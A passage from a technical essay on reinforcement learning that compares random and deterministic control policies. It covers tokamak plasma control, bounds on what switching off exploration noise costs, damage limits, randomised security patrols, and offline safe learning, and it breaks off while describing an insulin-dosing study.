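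| Controller | Algorithm | Entropy bonus | Commands per second | Action that ran on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, Degrave and colleagues | MPO | None | 10,000 | Mean |
| TCV, Tracey and colleagues | MPO | None | 10,000 | Probably the mean |
| DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues | SAC | α = 0.2 | 4,000 | Not stated |

The entropy bonus on DIII-D was large enough to affect which states the controller favored. The reward was at most 1 per step, while a state that let each of the 18 commands vary over twice as wide a range would earn an extra 0.2 × 18 × ln 2 = 2.5 per step. Switching off the noise when the controller runs does not remove this kind of bias, as SAC's failures on the toy problem showed.

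Still, the trained controllers achieved 70 to 80% of the maximum return in simulation. On the machine, the better pair kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target and its centre within 1 centimetre. The largest errors, about 4 centimetres, were in the height of the X-point, where the magnetic surfaces cross near the plasma's edge. Subbotin and colleagues attribute these mostly to differences between the simulated and real plasma. Training the same controllers at a lower temperature would show whether the entropy bonus also reduced accuracy.

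The deployments show that a controller can learn with noise in a simulator and then control a real, unstable plasma. The argument against noise on TCV is that disturbances grow quickly. This is a good reason to switch to the mean action, but none of the teams ran a noisy version of the same controller for comparison, so the deployments don't show how much the switch helped.

The number of experiments is also small. The main error statistics for DIII-D come from the last 100 milliseconds of control in 11 discharges. Even 11 discharges without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 24%, at the 95% confidence level.

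### How much return the switch can cost

In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) worked out how much return a designer can lose by training with noise and then switching it off. They studied white-noise policies, which add zero-mean random noise to a deterministic command. The noise does not depend on the state and is independent from step to step.

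Let J_D(θ) be the average return of the deterministic policy with parameters θ, and J_N(θ) its average return with the noise. For d commands, each with noise of standard deviation σ, they prove that

|J_D(θ) − J_N(θ)| ≤ Lσ√d.

The constant L measures how strongly the return reacts to changes in the actions, added up over the whole episode. Write B for Lσ√d, θ* for the best parameters without noise, and θ_N for the best parameters with noise, which are the ones that training looks for. Then

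J_D(θ*) ≤ J_N(θ*) + B ≤ J_N(θ_N) + B ≤ J_D(θ_N) + 2B.

The designer therefore loses at most 2B by training with noise, if training finds θ_N. Montenegro and colleagues also construct a problem in which the loss is at least 0.28B, so nobody can improve the general bound by more than a factor of about seven.

The loss can be much smaller than the bound. It is zero for the linear system near a set point, because the noise there does not change the mean of the best controller. The bound can be huge, since L can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 may multiply the bound by 100.

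The theorem requires that a small change in an action never causes a sudden jump in return, and a failure limit can violate this requirement. Suppose a machine earns y for running at any load y up to 1, but a higher load breaks it and earns −10. The controller chooses a target load, and training adds Gaussian noise to it. Without noise, the best target is 1. The table shows the best target with noise, which is also the return after the noise is switched off. The last column gives the chance that the controller, running without noise, breaks the machine if an outside disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.05 acts on the load.

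| Training noise σ | Best target | Return with noise on | Chance of a break per training step | Chance of a break under the later disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.502 | 0.431 | 0.64% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.692 | 0.30% | 0.000002% |
| 0.05 | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 0.01 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.024% | 24% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

By the theorem's measure, the distance between the target and 1 is lost performance, but an engineer who expects disturbances would call it a safety margin. The controller learned to keep this margin because its own noise during training made the edge dangerous, much as SARSA learns to keep away from the cliff. Training used no entropy bonus, so the margin comes entirely from the noise, and it remains when the noise is removed.

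In this example, the sudden drop in reward also means that no fixed L makes the bound hold at every noise level. The loss is 2.5 times σ at σ = 0.2 and 3.5 times σ at σ = 0.01, and the multiple keeps rising as σ shrinks.

Neither type of tokamak controller fits the theory exactly. Montenegro and colleagues keep the size of the noise fixed, because none of the known guarantees on how much data training needs hold when the algorithm learns it. The TCV network and SAC both learn the standard deviations of their noise, and SAC also rewards entropy. In episodes of fixed length, an entropy bonus for fixed noise would be a constant, as in the linear problem, so the theory doesn't cover objective bias.

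### How much noise to train with

The bound suggests training with as little noise as possible, but too little noise slows learning, as in Kim and Yang's tests on linear systems. If the commands hardly differ, chance variation in the results hides the effect of changing them.

Montenegro and colleagues calculate that, at a fixed noise level, halving the tolerated error takes about 8 times as much data, but the loss from switching off the noise remains. To remove that loss, the designer has to reduce the noise in proportion to the error. Halving the error then takes about 32 times as much data if the machine responds smoothly enough to its commands, and about 128 times as much under weaker assumptions. These figures ignore logarithmic factors and apply only to problems whose local optima are all nearly as good as the best solution.

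Experiments on three simulated robots tested five noise variances, from 0.01 to 100. Each training run had 2,000 updates of 100 episodes. As the theory predicts, the gap between the noisy and noise-free returns widened as the noise grew. Intermediate variances produced the best deterministic controllers: 1 for the swimming robot and 10 for the hopping and running robots.

A variance of 10 is very large for the hopper, whose commands run from −1 to 1. With a mean of zero, about three quarters of the random draws would fall outside that range. Such noise is harmless in a simulator but could damage a real machine. The best noise level for training may therefore be far too high for operation, which is a strong practical argument for switching the noise off after training.

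A designer can also add noise to the policy's parameters instead of its actions. The algorithm draws the parameters once at the start of an episode, and the controller then behaves deterministically until the end. The same kind of bound holds, but d is the number of parameters instead of the number of commands. For the TCV network, √d would be 516 instead of 4.4, so parameter noise suits small controllers better. It has an advantage in long episodes, though, because action noise enters again at every step. In the tests, parameter noise did better than action noise on the swimming robot, which had the longest episodes and few parameters, and worse on the other two.

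### Average limits after the noise is gone

Safety requirements often limit an average quantity, such as the number of overloads per hour. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to such limits. Its algorithm, C-PG, gives each constraint a weight and adjusts it during training, much as SAC adjusts its temperature to meet an entropy target.

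The bound on the return also applies to each average cost, so turning off the noise changes each one by at most Lσ√d. A designer can allow for this when setting the training limit. If the limit is 25 and the bound is 3, training the noisy policy to a limit of 22 keeps the deterministic policy's average cost at or below 25. This requires a value for L, which is rarely available for a real machine.

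Learning under constraints takes much more data. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the tolerated error, halving the error multiplies the data requirement by about 64 in the easiest class of problems Montenegro and colleagues consider and by 256 in the hardest. They acknowledge that such low noise may be impractical. They compare these data requirements with those of an earlier method that learns a deterministic policy directly and explores only through the randomness of its surroundings. That method needs data in proportion to the 18th power of the accuracy, so halving the error takes about 260,000 times as much.

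Their guarantee is also weaker than these figures suggest. C-PG caps the Lagrange multipliers, which weight the constraints, and the cap is inversely proportional to a setting that must shrink along with the error. The bound for the deterministic policy includes the noise multiplied by this cap. If the noise and the setting shrink at the same rate, that product stays constant, so the bound never reaches zero. Bringing it to zero would take even less noise and more data, unless the multipliers stay well below their cap.

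In one experiment, C-PG learned to cross a grid with walls under a single cost limit in fewer episodes than two existing algorithms. All three learned stochastic policies, so this comparison does not test the effect of switching off the noise. Montenegro and colleagues report that their methods also work well on continuous control tasks, especially when they deploy the deterministic policy.

### When the mean hits the obstacle

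The mean of a random policy can be an action that the policy almost never takes. Suppose a vehicle has to pass a post and will hit it if it comes within 0.5 metres of the post's centre. The policy steers the vehicle about 1 metre to the left 60% of the time and about 1 metre to the right 40% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres on each side.

| What the vehicle runs | Sideways position | Chance of hitting the post |
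|---|---|---|
| Random policy | About −1 or +1 | 0.6% |
| Mean action | −0.2 | 100% |
| Mode | −1 | 0 |

Either side is a good choice, but their average is not. An ordinary SAC policy has a single Gaussian, so it would normally have settled on one side during training. The danger arises with flow policies and mixtures of Gaussians, because they can keep both sides.

Even with a single Gaussian, SAC's squashing function can make the mean and the mode of the commands differ. If the Gaussian has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average command after squashing is 0.69 and the most likely command is 0.90. SAC implementations usually squash the Gaussian's mean, which gives 0.76. All three are reasonable definitions of the policy without its noise, but the differences between them matter on a machine with little room for error.

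The mode is safer in the obstacle example, and Massiani and colleagues proved it safe for finite action lists when the penalties are large enough. But the mode can fail when a task depends on the right mixture of actions. Suppose a hybrid truck must finish its trip with the battery as full as at the start, which requires running the engine 30% of the time. A policy that turns the engine on with a probability of 30% at every step roughly achieves this. The mode of that policy never turns the engine on, so the battery runs down. In practice the policy's action probabilities would also change as the charge fell, so the error would be smaller but in the same direction.

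### A limit that only the noisy policy meets

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) studied a simulated truck of this kind in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*. The controller decides when to run the engine, how hard to run it, and how much ammonia to feed to the exhaust treatment. The battery charge must be between 54.8% and 55.2% at the end of the trip.

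They prove a bound on how much the deterministic policy can miss such a target. Let Φ(u) be the final charge after the sequence of commands u. The noisy policy adds zero-mean noise to a mean sequence ū, independently at each step, and the deterministic policy executes ū. The violation is the distance between the final charge and the permitted band. Then

deterministic violation ≤ average noisy violation + ½C × (sum of the noise variances over all commands and steps),

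where C limits the curvature of Φ, or how quickly the effect of a command changes with its size.

The proof has three steps:

1. The distance to a band is a convex function, so the violation at the average final charge is no larger than the average violation.
2. The noise has zero mean, so its first-order effects on the final charge cancel. The average final charge can differ from Φ(ū) only through the curvature, by at most ½C times the summed variance.
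3. Moving the final charge by some amount changes the violation by at most the same amount. Adding this to the first step gives the bound.

If Φ is linear, then C is zero and the deterministic policy violates the limit no more than the noisy policy does on average. If Φ is curved, the deterministic policy may violate the limit even when the noisy policy met it in training.

The post example offers a simple check of the theorem. The vehicle always passes exactly 1 metre from the post's centre, on the left 60% of the time, and its squared distance from the centre must be at least 0.25. The noisy policy always meets this requirement. The squared distance has a curvature of 2 and the position has a variance of 0.96, so the theorem allows the mean action to violate the requirement by up to 0.96. The mean action's squared distance is 0.04, which misses the requirement by 0.21. The bound holds,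 but it is more than four times the actual violation.

On long trips the bound can be too loose to be useful. Over 3,000 steps with a single command and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the variances add up to 30. The extra term then stays below 0.2 percentage points of charge only if C is below 0.00013.

This bound shrinks faster than the one from Montenegro and colleagues as the noise falls. Halving σ halves their bound but cuts the curvature term to a quarter, because the first-order effects cancel. A designer who plans to deploy the mean therefore has reason to reduce the noise towards the end of training, although this slows learning and leaves a smaller margin.

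Rownak and colleagues trained each controller to handle different priorities among six costs, such as fuel and battery wear, then ran it without noise at 32 settings of these priorities. The table shows how many of the 32 finished in the permitted band, averaged over ten training runs. The comparison method is a version of PPO with the same constraint handling.

| Route | Used in training | New method | PPO version |
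|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty test cycle | Yes | 23.2 | 15.9 |
| Recorded route 1 | Yes | 31.7 | 27.9 |
| Highway cycle | Yes | 31.9 | 25.0 |
| Recorded route 2 | Yes | 31.6 | 30.6 |
| Monitoring cycle | No | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Recorded route 3 | No | 26.7 | 5.1 |

Late in training, with the noise on, the new method met the limit 99.7% of the time and the PPO version 99.9%. Rownak and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the two controllers differ most without noise. But neither had trained on the route in that row, so the result mixes the effects of switching off the noise and changing the route.

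The evidence is clearer on the highway cycle. With noise, the PPO version met the limit more than 99.7% of the time. Without noise, one of its ten training runs missed the band at 26 of the 32 settings and another missed it at 30, and the battery finished 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points too low.

Curvature may not be the whole explanation. The theorem assumes the engine's on-off decisions stay fixed, but switching from random to deterministic control can change them. If the deterministic policy takes the more likely setting at each step, an engine that the noisy policy started only occasionally may hardly run at all. That would leave the battery too low, which is what happened. Rownak and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by removing the noise from the engine's power while still drawing its on-off decisions at random.

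Their own remedy keeps a minimum penalty for violations even after the policy meets the limit in noisy training. Ordinary methods let the penalty fade at that point, here by 1% per update. The new method also rewards the policy along the way for heading towards the right final charge. Without this reward, the truck's charge finished up to 12 percentage points below the band under the deterministic policy. The evidence for the minimum penalty is weaker, because changing it from 5% to 75% of the maximum penalty made no difference to whether the controller with equal priorities ended in the band on all six routes.

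### Reliability, safety and traceability

Montenegro and colleagues write that random policies typically do not meet the standards of reliability, safety and traceability in applications such as driving and industrial plants. This claim motivates their work, but their experiments measure return and do not test it.

The claim about traceability is the easiest to defend. After an accident, an investigator can feed the recorded sensor readings into a deterministic controller and see the same commands again. A random controller also allows this if it records its random numbers or the seed that generates them, so the deterministic controller's advantage is mostly convenience. The replay also has to run on suitable hardware. TCV's control computer has a different type of processor from the training machines, and Degrave and colleagues had to make sure the network was accurate enough on it. The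 network has 266,280 parameters, so a replay shows which command it gave but does not explain why.

A deterministic controller also takes fewer runs to test. In a simulator without other randomness, one run is enough to see what it does in a given situation. The random policy that passes the post would need about 480 runs for a 95% chance of at least one collision. On a real machine, sensor noise and disturbances remain, so the engineer still needs many runs.

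Whether switching off the noise improves safety depends on the controller. Doing so prevents the accidents that the noise would cause, but the vehicle at the post becomes far more dangerous when it runs the mean of its policy. Results from noisy training therefore cannot replace tests of the deterministic controller in the exact form that will run on the machine.

Any fault in that controller will recur whenever the same situation does. This helps engineers find it, but it also helps anyone who wants to exploit it.

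## Damage limits and patrols: where randomness is required

The theorem that some deterministic policy is always optimal assumes that expected return is the only objective and that the system does not adapt to the policy. A limit on average damage violates the first assumption, and an opponent who studies the controller violates the second. In either case, the best policy may have to be random. Randomness might also help a controller that has learned a faulty model from old records, but there is less evidence for this.

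### An average limit can require a mixture

In a constrained Markov decision process, each action has a reward and a second quantity, such as damage, whose expected total must stay within a limit. Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a fast road, which earns 2 and causes 10 units of wear, or a slow road, which earns 1 and causes none. If average wear must not exceed 4, always taking the fast road breaks the limit, and always taking the slow road earns only 1. Taking the fast road with 40% probability earns 1.4 on average and causes an average of exactly 4 units of wear.

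Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy that maximises reward alone would break the damage limit, the best permitted policy causes exactly as much average damage as the limit allows. If it caused less, a designer could mix in a small share of a policy that maximises reward alone. Average reward and average damage both change in proportion to that share, so a small enough share would raise the reward without breaking the limit, and the original policy could not have been the best. A problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, and often none of them causes exactly the permitted amount of damage.

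But very little randomness is needed. According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), a problem with one limit and a fixed starting state has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. For problems with W limits, *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) describes another optimal method, drawing one of W + 1 deterministic policies at random at the start and following it to the end. The delivery company could toss a weighted coin each morning to choose which of two fixed routes the vehicle follows that day.

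The randomness can also come from the surroundings. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, prove that a deterministic policy can be optimal if no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. A finely measured temperature comes close to meeting this condition. If the vehicle takes the fast road on the warmest 40% of mornings, the state determines every choice. The vehicle can also follow a calendar, without any random numbers. Taking the fast road on two days out of every five earns 1.4 and causes 4 units of wear a day on average.

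*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that randomizing is also unnecessary if the limit applies again at every later point in the task. Every branch of a random choice must then meet the limit on its own, so the controller can follow the branch with the highest reward. If the limit is an average that applies only at the start, a branch with low damage can offset one with high damage, which is why randomizing can increase the reward.

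### A damage limit of five

A limit on average damage can permit a lot of damage in a single episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a controller repeatedly chooses between left and right. Going left earns a reward of 1, causes one unit of damage and leaves the controller where it was. Going right ends the episode.

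Suppose average damage may not exceed 5. The best policy that depends only on the current state goes left with probability 5/6, or c/(1 + c) for a limit of c. Its damage averages 5 but exceeds 5 in any episode where the controller goes left six times in a row, which happens in (5/6)⁶ = 33.5% of episodes. A policy that also depends on the damage so far can go left five times and then right. The table compares these two policies with more cautious random ones.

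| Policy | Average damage and return | Episodes that earn nothing | Damage above 5 | Damage above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left with probability 5/6 | 5 | 17% | 33.5% | 13.5% |
| Left with probability 1/2 | 1 | 50% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| Left with probability 0.46 | 0.87 | 54% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Left five times, then right | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counting policy earns as much on average as the first random policy and never exceeds 5. Making the random policy cautious enough to reduce its chance of exceeding 5 to 1% cuts the return by more than four fifths. If the limit must hold in every episode and the policy can depend only on the current state, the only permitted policy is to go right at once and earn nothing.

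Castellano and colleagues also tried a version in which going left causes damage only 60% of the time. The best random policy goes left 89% of the time. It earns 8.3 on average, and so does the counting policy, which keeps going left until the fifth unit of damage. But the counting policy always earns at least 5, while the random policy earns nothing in 11% of episodes and still exceeds the damage limit in a third of all episodes.

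An engineer whose statistical test covered only average damage would accept both policies. Standard terms such as "zero constraint violation" can also hide the difference between them. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, learns without violating its constraint. It starts with a policy that the designer already knows to be safe and tries others only when a pessimistic estimate of their cost is within the limit. But the constraint applies to each policy's expected cost, so the policy that goes left with probability 5/6 does not violate it.

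The appropriate limit depends on how the damage adds up. The owner of a large fleet pays for total tyre wear, so an average limit makes sense. An average limit does not suit a part that breaks at the sixth overload, because low damage in other episodes won't prevent the failure.

### What counting requires

Castellano and colleagues add the remaining damage budget to the state. The budget starts at 5 and falls by one with each unit of damage. This multiplies the number of states by six, and the controller needs a reliable damage signal at every step. If its sensor misses 10% of the damage in the example, the controller exceeds the limit in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of episodes, because missing any of the first five units is enough to put it over. It exceeds the limit more often than the random policy does, but usually by only one or two units.

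The controller also has to know how much budget each action requires. The minimum budget k(s, a) satisfies

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ],

where d is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. An algorithm finds these budgets by starting from zero everywhere and applying the formula until nothing changes. In the example, going right needs a budget of 0 and going left needs 1, so the controller may go left as long as at least one unit remains. The permitted policies are exactly those that never take an action whose minimum budget exceeds what is left. This is an action mask that tightens as damage accumulates.

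The formula depends on which transitions are possible and ignores how likely they are. That makes the budgets easier to learn than an optimal policy, because the algorithm has to see each transition only once. Castellano and colleagues show that it is enough to sample every state and action

(1/μ) ln(2|S|²|A|/δ)

times, where μ is the smallest nonzero transition probability, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the tolerated chance of missing a transition. With 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 1,429 samples for each pair, or about 570,000 in total. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, each pair needs about 14 million samples. The method also has to be able to start from any state, which in practice usually means a simulator.

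Ignoring probabilities can make the limit far too strict. Suppose a machine has to run for 1,000 steps, and every available action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one unit of damage. Its average total damage is 0.001, but its minimum budget is 1,000 because damage is possible at every step. No policy can therefore guarantee staying within a limit of 5. A guarantee that holds with certainty suits systems whose damage the controller can reliably avoid. For other systems, the designer has to accept some probability of exceeding the limit.

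### Computing deterministic policies under a limit

Linear programming efficiently finds the best random policy under a limit on an average, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in polynomial time. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows that a nearly optimal deterministic policy can be found in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the required accuracy. The method covers limits on an average and limits that must hold with certainty, either at the end of an episode or throughout it.

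McMahan's algorithm reverses the problem by finding the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a given reward. The controller keeps track of a demand, which is the average reward it still has to earn. Suppose the demand is 5, and an action with no immediate reward leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. The controller can demand 4 in X and 6 in Y, or 0 in X and 10 in Y, or any other pair that averages at least 5. It chooses the action and the pair of demands with the lowest cost. When there are many next states, there are too many combinations to check, so the algorithm sets the demands one state at a time and rounds them.

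The resulting policy is deterministic, but like the counting policy it needs a memory, in this case of the current demand. It can still earn less than a random policy. If the delivery vehicle makes a single trip, the best deterministic policy takes the slow road and earns 1, while a random policy can earn 1.4. The method also cannot limit the probability that the cost exceeds a given level, or enforce several of the limits it covers at once. McMahan points out that these problems are hard even to approximate.

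McMahan argues that people can predict and trust deterministic policies, and that these policies make it easier for several machines to coordinate. A car that changes lanes at random is a hazard to other drivers even if its average cost is within the limit. Designers of larger systems can instead train a random policy and then switch off its noise, as Montenegro and colleagues do, if they account for the resulting change in average cost.

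A running budget can also enforce an average limit, but the obvious version fails when transitions are random. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, explain why. Suppose the budget is 5 and an action leads with equal probability to a state with an unavoidable future cost of 0 or to one with an unavoidable future cost of 10. The average is 5, so the action is permitted. But if the controller lands in the expensive state with 5 units left, it no longer has any permitted action. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore reset the budget after each transition:

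new budget = lowest expected cost from the new state + (old budget − lowest expected cost of the action taken)/γ.

Without discounting, the new damage budget in the example is 10 in the high-damage state and 0 in the low-damage one, so it still averages 5, and a permitted action always exists. Every policy that follows this rule provably meets the average limit, although the rule can exclude some policies that also meet it. In a small grid world, following the rule gave the optimal reward when moves were reliable and slightly less when they were random. The rule still does not guarantee that a single episode stays within the average limit, and half the episodes in the example cause damage of 10.

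### An opponent who can predict

Wear does not depend on whether anyone can predict the vehicle's route, so a fixed schedule can limit it as well as random choice can. Patrols need random routes because an attacker can learn a fixed schedule.

Suppose a guard can protect one of two gates each night. A successful attack costs 1 at the minor gate and 3 at the major gate, and an attack on a protected gate costs nothing. The attacker knows how often the guard protects each gate but not where the guard will be tonight. If the guard protects the minor gate with probability p, an attack there costs 1 − p on average and an attack on the major gate costs 3p. The attacker picks the larger, so the guard does best by making them equal:

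1 − p = 3p, so p = 1/4.

| Chance of protecting the major gate | Expected loss at the minor gate | Expected loss at the major gate | Loss against the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0% | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The best mixture limits the loss to 0.75, while always guarding the major gate loses 1. Choosing evenly between the gates, which has the highest entropy, loses 1.5, so in this problem the most random policy is worse than always guarding the major gate.

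A guard who protects the major gate for three nights and the minor gate on the fourth, in a fixed rotation, has the same frequencies as the best mixture, but an attacker who knows the rotation can wait for the fourth night and cause a loss of 3. The draws therefore have to be independent, and the random numbers have to stay secret until the night is over. They can safely be recorded for a later investigation.

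Whether randomness helps also depends on what the attacker can see. If the attacker can watch the gates before choosing, the mixture loses 1 on three nights out of four and 3 on the other, or 1.5 on average, while always guarding the major gate loses only 1. Against an attacker who picks a gate by tossing a coin, the fixed guard loses 0.5 on average and the mixture 0.75. Gusts of wind and worn tyres are like the second case because they do not adapt to the controller, so a designer who faces only such disturbances gains nothing from being unpredictable.

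A MaxEnt learner will not find the right mixture by itself. Suppose it trains against an attacker who uses the best mixture, attacking the minor gate three quarters of the time. The expected loss is then 0.75 whichever gate the guard protects, so the MaxEnt policy chooses evenly between the gates at every temperature above zero. A new attacker can exploit this to cause an expected loss of 1.5. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem about adversaries who change the reward does not help here, because the temperature determines what their adversary can do, while this attacker's options depend on the gates.

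The outcome is better if the objective includes the attacker's response. Suppose the guard minimises the loss against the best attack minus α times the entropy. The best policy still puts the guard at the major gate 75% of the time until α exceeds 3/ln 3 = 2.73, because any change from 75% raises the loss by more than it raises the entropy bonus. Above α = 4.33, the guard is so random that the loss is greater than if the guard never left the major gate.

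Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using such mixtures in 2007, when a program called ARMOR started randomising vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols, giving more weight to more valuable targets. The US Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in 2011. Its developers reported that earlier patrols had followed a weekly pattern, which disappeared under the program, and that a team of mock attackers judged deterrence to be stronger afterwards. This is reasonable evidence that the schedules became harder to predict, but weak evidence about how many attacks the patrols prevented, because attacks on ports are rare and a before-and-after comparison in one port cannot rule out other causes.

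### Errors in a model learned from records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller only on recorded data. This suits machines that are too dangerous to experiment with, but the controller's estimates for actions missing from the data cannot be tested during training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that stochastic policies were safer in this setting.

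Their controller, CDT, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It takes as input recent states and actions, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed, and predicts the next action. The standard version samples the action from a predicted Gaussian distribution and is trained with a small entropy bonus. Liu and colleagues compared it with a deterministic version on five simulated robot tasks. The table gives the average cost as a multiple of the limit, so values above 1 are over the limit.

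| Task | Random CDT | Deterministic CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| Car-Circle | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| Car-Run | 0.45 | 17.53 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Drone-Run | 0.58 | 1.36 |
| Average | 0.72 | 4.55 |

The random version met the limit on every task. It earned slightly less reward, 83.0 against 86.0 on a scale where 100 is the best recorded run. Most of the difference in average cost comes from Car-Run. Without that task, the averages are 0.79 and 1.30, still a consistent advantage but a much smaller one. Each figure is based on three training runs with 20 episodes each.

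The random version of CDT also did better in a second comparison, which left out the extra training examples that teach CDT to put the cost target first when the two targets conflict. Its average cost was 1.54, compared with 4.42 for an ordinary deterministic decision transformer with a cost target.

Removing the entropy bonus while keeping the random policy barely changed the average cost, from 0.72 to 0.74, although on Car-Circle the cost rose from 0.85 to 1.07. The result favours predicting a distribution over actions rather than a single action, but gives little support for maximising entropy.

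Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they call a conjecture. Suppose three actions earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and only the third causes damage, of 10 units. The records contain only the first two, so the controller may assume that the third is also safe. A deterministic policy then takes the third action every time, causing 10 units of damage each time. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to their rewards takes it half the time, causing an average of 5 units.

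Spreading the choice helps here because the favourite action is the dangerous one. If the second action were the favourite and the controller still took the third action one time in six, randomness would raise the average cost from 0 to 1.67. In general, spreading the choice reduces the expected cost only if the favourite is more dangerous on average than the alternatives. That can easily happen when a controller picks the action with the highest estimated value, since the highest estimate is often an overestimate. CDT instead imitates recorded actions that fit its targets, so the example describes other offline methods better.

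Halving the average cost also helps little if the third action destroys the machine. A controller that takes this action half the time has a 99.9% chance of taking it at least once in ten visits.

The benefit may also come from training. A deterministic decision transformer normally learns by minimising the squared error of its predicted actions, whereas the random CDT learns both a mean and a spread. Where the recorded actions disagree, the random CDT can predict a wide spread, which reduces the influence of those examples on the mean. If this explains the result, the random CDT would stay safe when it runs its mean action. Testing the same trained network with and without its noise would show how much of the benefit comes from random execution.

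Later studies confirm part of the result. Brahmanage and Kumar ran CDT on 38 tasks with three cost limits each. With the limit scaled to 1, its average cost on the five original tasks was again below the limit, between 0.65 and 0.98. It averaged slightly over the limit on the 21 navigation tasks (1.06) and on the eight tasks from the simulator that Liu and colleagues had used (1.04), and under it on the nine driving tasks (0.80). Their main comparison did not include a deterministic version of CDT, so it does not repeat the test that matters here.

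Newer methods rely on better estimates of danger instead of more randomness. Brahmanage and Kumar's own method, which learns only from actions that fit the remaining budget, lowered the average cost to 0.57 on the navigation tasks and 0.67 on the eight simulator tasks, though it earned less reward than CDT on both. On the driving tasks, its average cost was 0.81, about the same as CDT's, and it earned more reward. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that giving a decision transformer a cost target is not enough to make it safe. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a transformer with separate estimates of future reward and cost, and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks each proposed action when the controller runs. So far, the evidence that random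 policies are safer in offline learning comes mainly from five tasks in one study.

### Calculating how much randomness to use

In the damage and patrol problems, the designer can calculate the right probabilities from the costs, the damage limit and the opponent's options. The best policies all have an entropy below 0.69, which is the entropy of two equally likely actions.

| Problem | Best probabilities | Entropy | Result | Result of an even choice |
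|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, average wear of at most 4 | 40% fast, 60% slow | 0.67 | Earns 1.4 | Wear of 5, over the limit |
| Average damage of at most 5, no counter | 83% left, 17% right | 0.45 | Earns 5 | Earns 1 |
| Two gates | 75% major, 25% minor | 0.56 | Loses 0.75 | Loses 1.5 |

The contrast with a MaxEnt policy is greater in larger problems. A controller with 100 states and one average limit has to randomise in at most one of them, whereas a MaxEnt policy randomises wherever it has a choice.

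Setting a target entropy would not solve this, even if the designer knew the right value. A guard who protects the minor gate 75% of the time has the same entropy (0.56) as the best guard, but loses 2.25 to an attacker who chooses the major gate.

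## An insulin controller: policies accepted only with high statistical confidence

The guard in the patrol problem could calculate the best mixture because they knew how much harm each attack would do. Nobody knows in advance how a particular patient will respond to a change in insulin dosing, so a doctor has to judge a new dosing policy from data. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built an algorithm that changes a simulated patient's dosing policy only if the new one passes a statistical safety test.

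### A dose calculator for one patient

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so many inject it before meals. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which causes harm in the long term. Too much can push it so low that the person becomes confused, falls into a coma or dies. A bolus calculator works out the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target)/CF + carbohydrate in the meal/CR.

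Somebody has to tune CR and CF for each patient. When blood sugar is at the target of 108 mg/dL, the first term is zero, so the dose for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate is 6 units of insulin if CR is 10 and 7.1 units if CR is 8.5. For the simulated adult in the main experiment, a CR of 10 is nearly ideal, while a CR of 8.5 often causes low blood sugar.

The experiment assumes that a doctor has chosen a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. The old policy draws one pair of values at random each day and uses it all day, which is a form of the parameter noise mentioned for the tokamak. The algorithm may replace the doctor's range with one of 27 smaller ranges, each a quarter of its size.

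The reward penalises the squared distance of each blood sugar reading from 108 mg/dL, with twice the weight on readings below it. The safety condition is based on a second score, which uses only the readings below 108. It requires that the algorithm have at most a 5% chance of returning a policy with more low blood sugar than the old one. This chance is over the possible sets of data, since a different set of days could lead the algorithm to choose a different policy.

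### Choosing and testing

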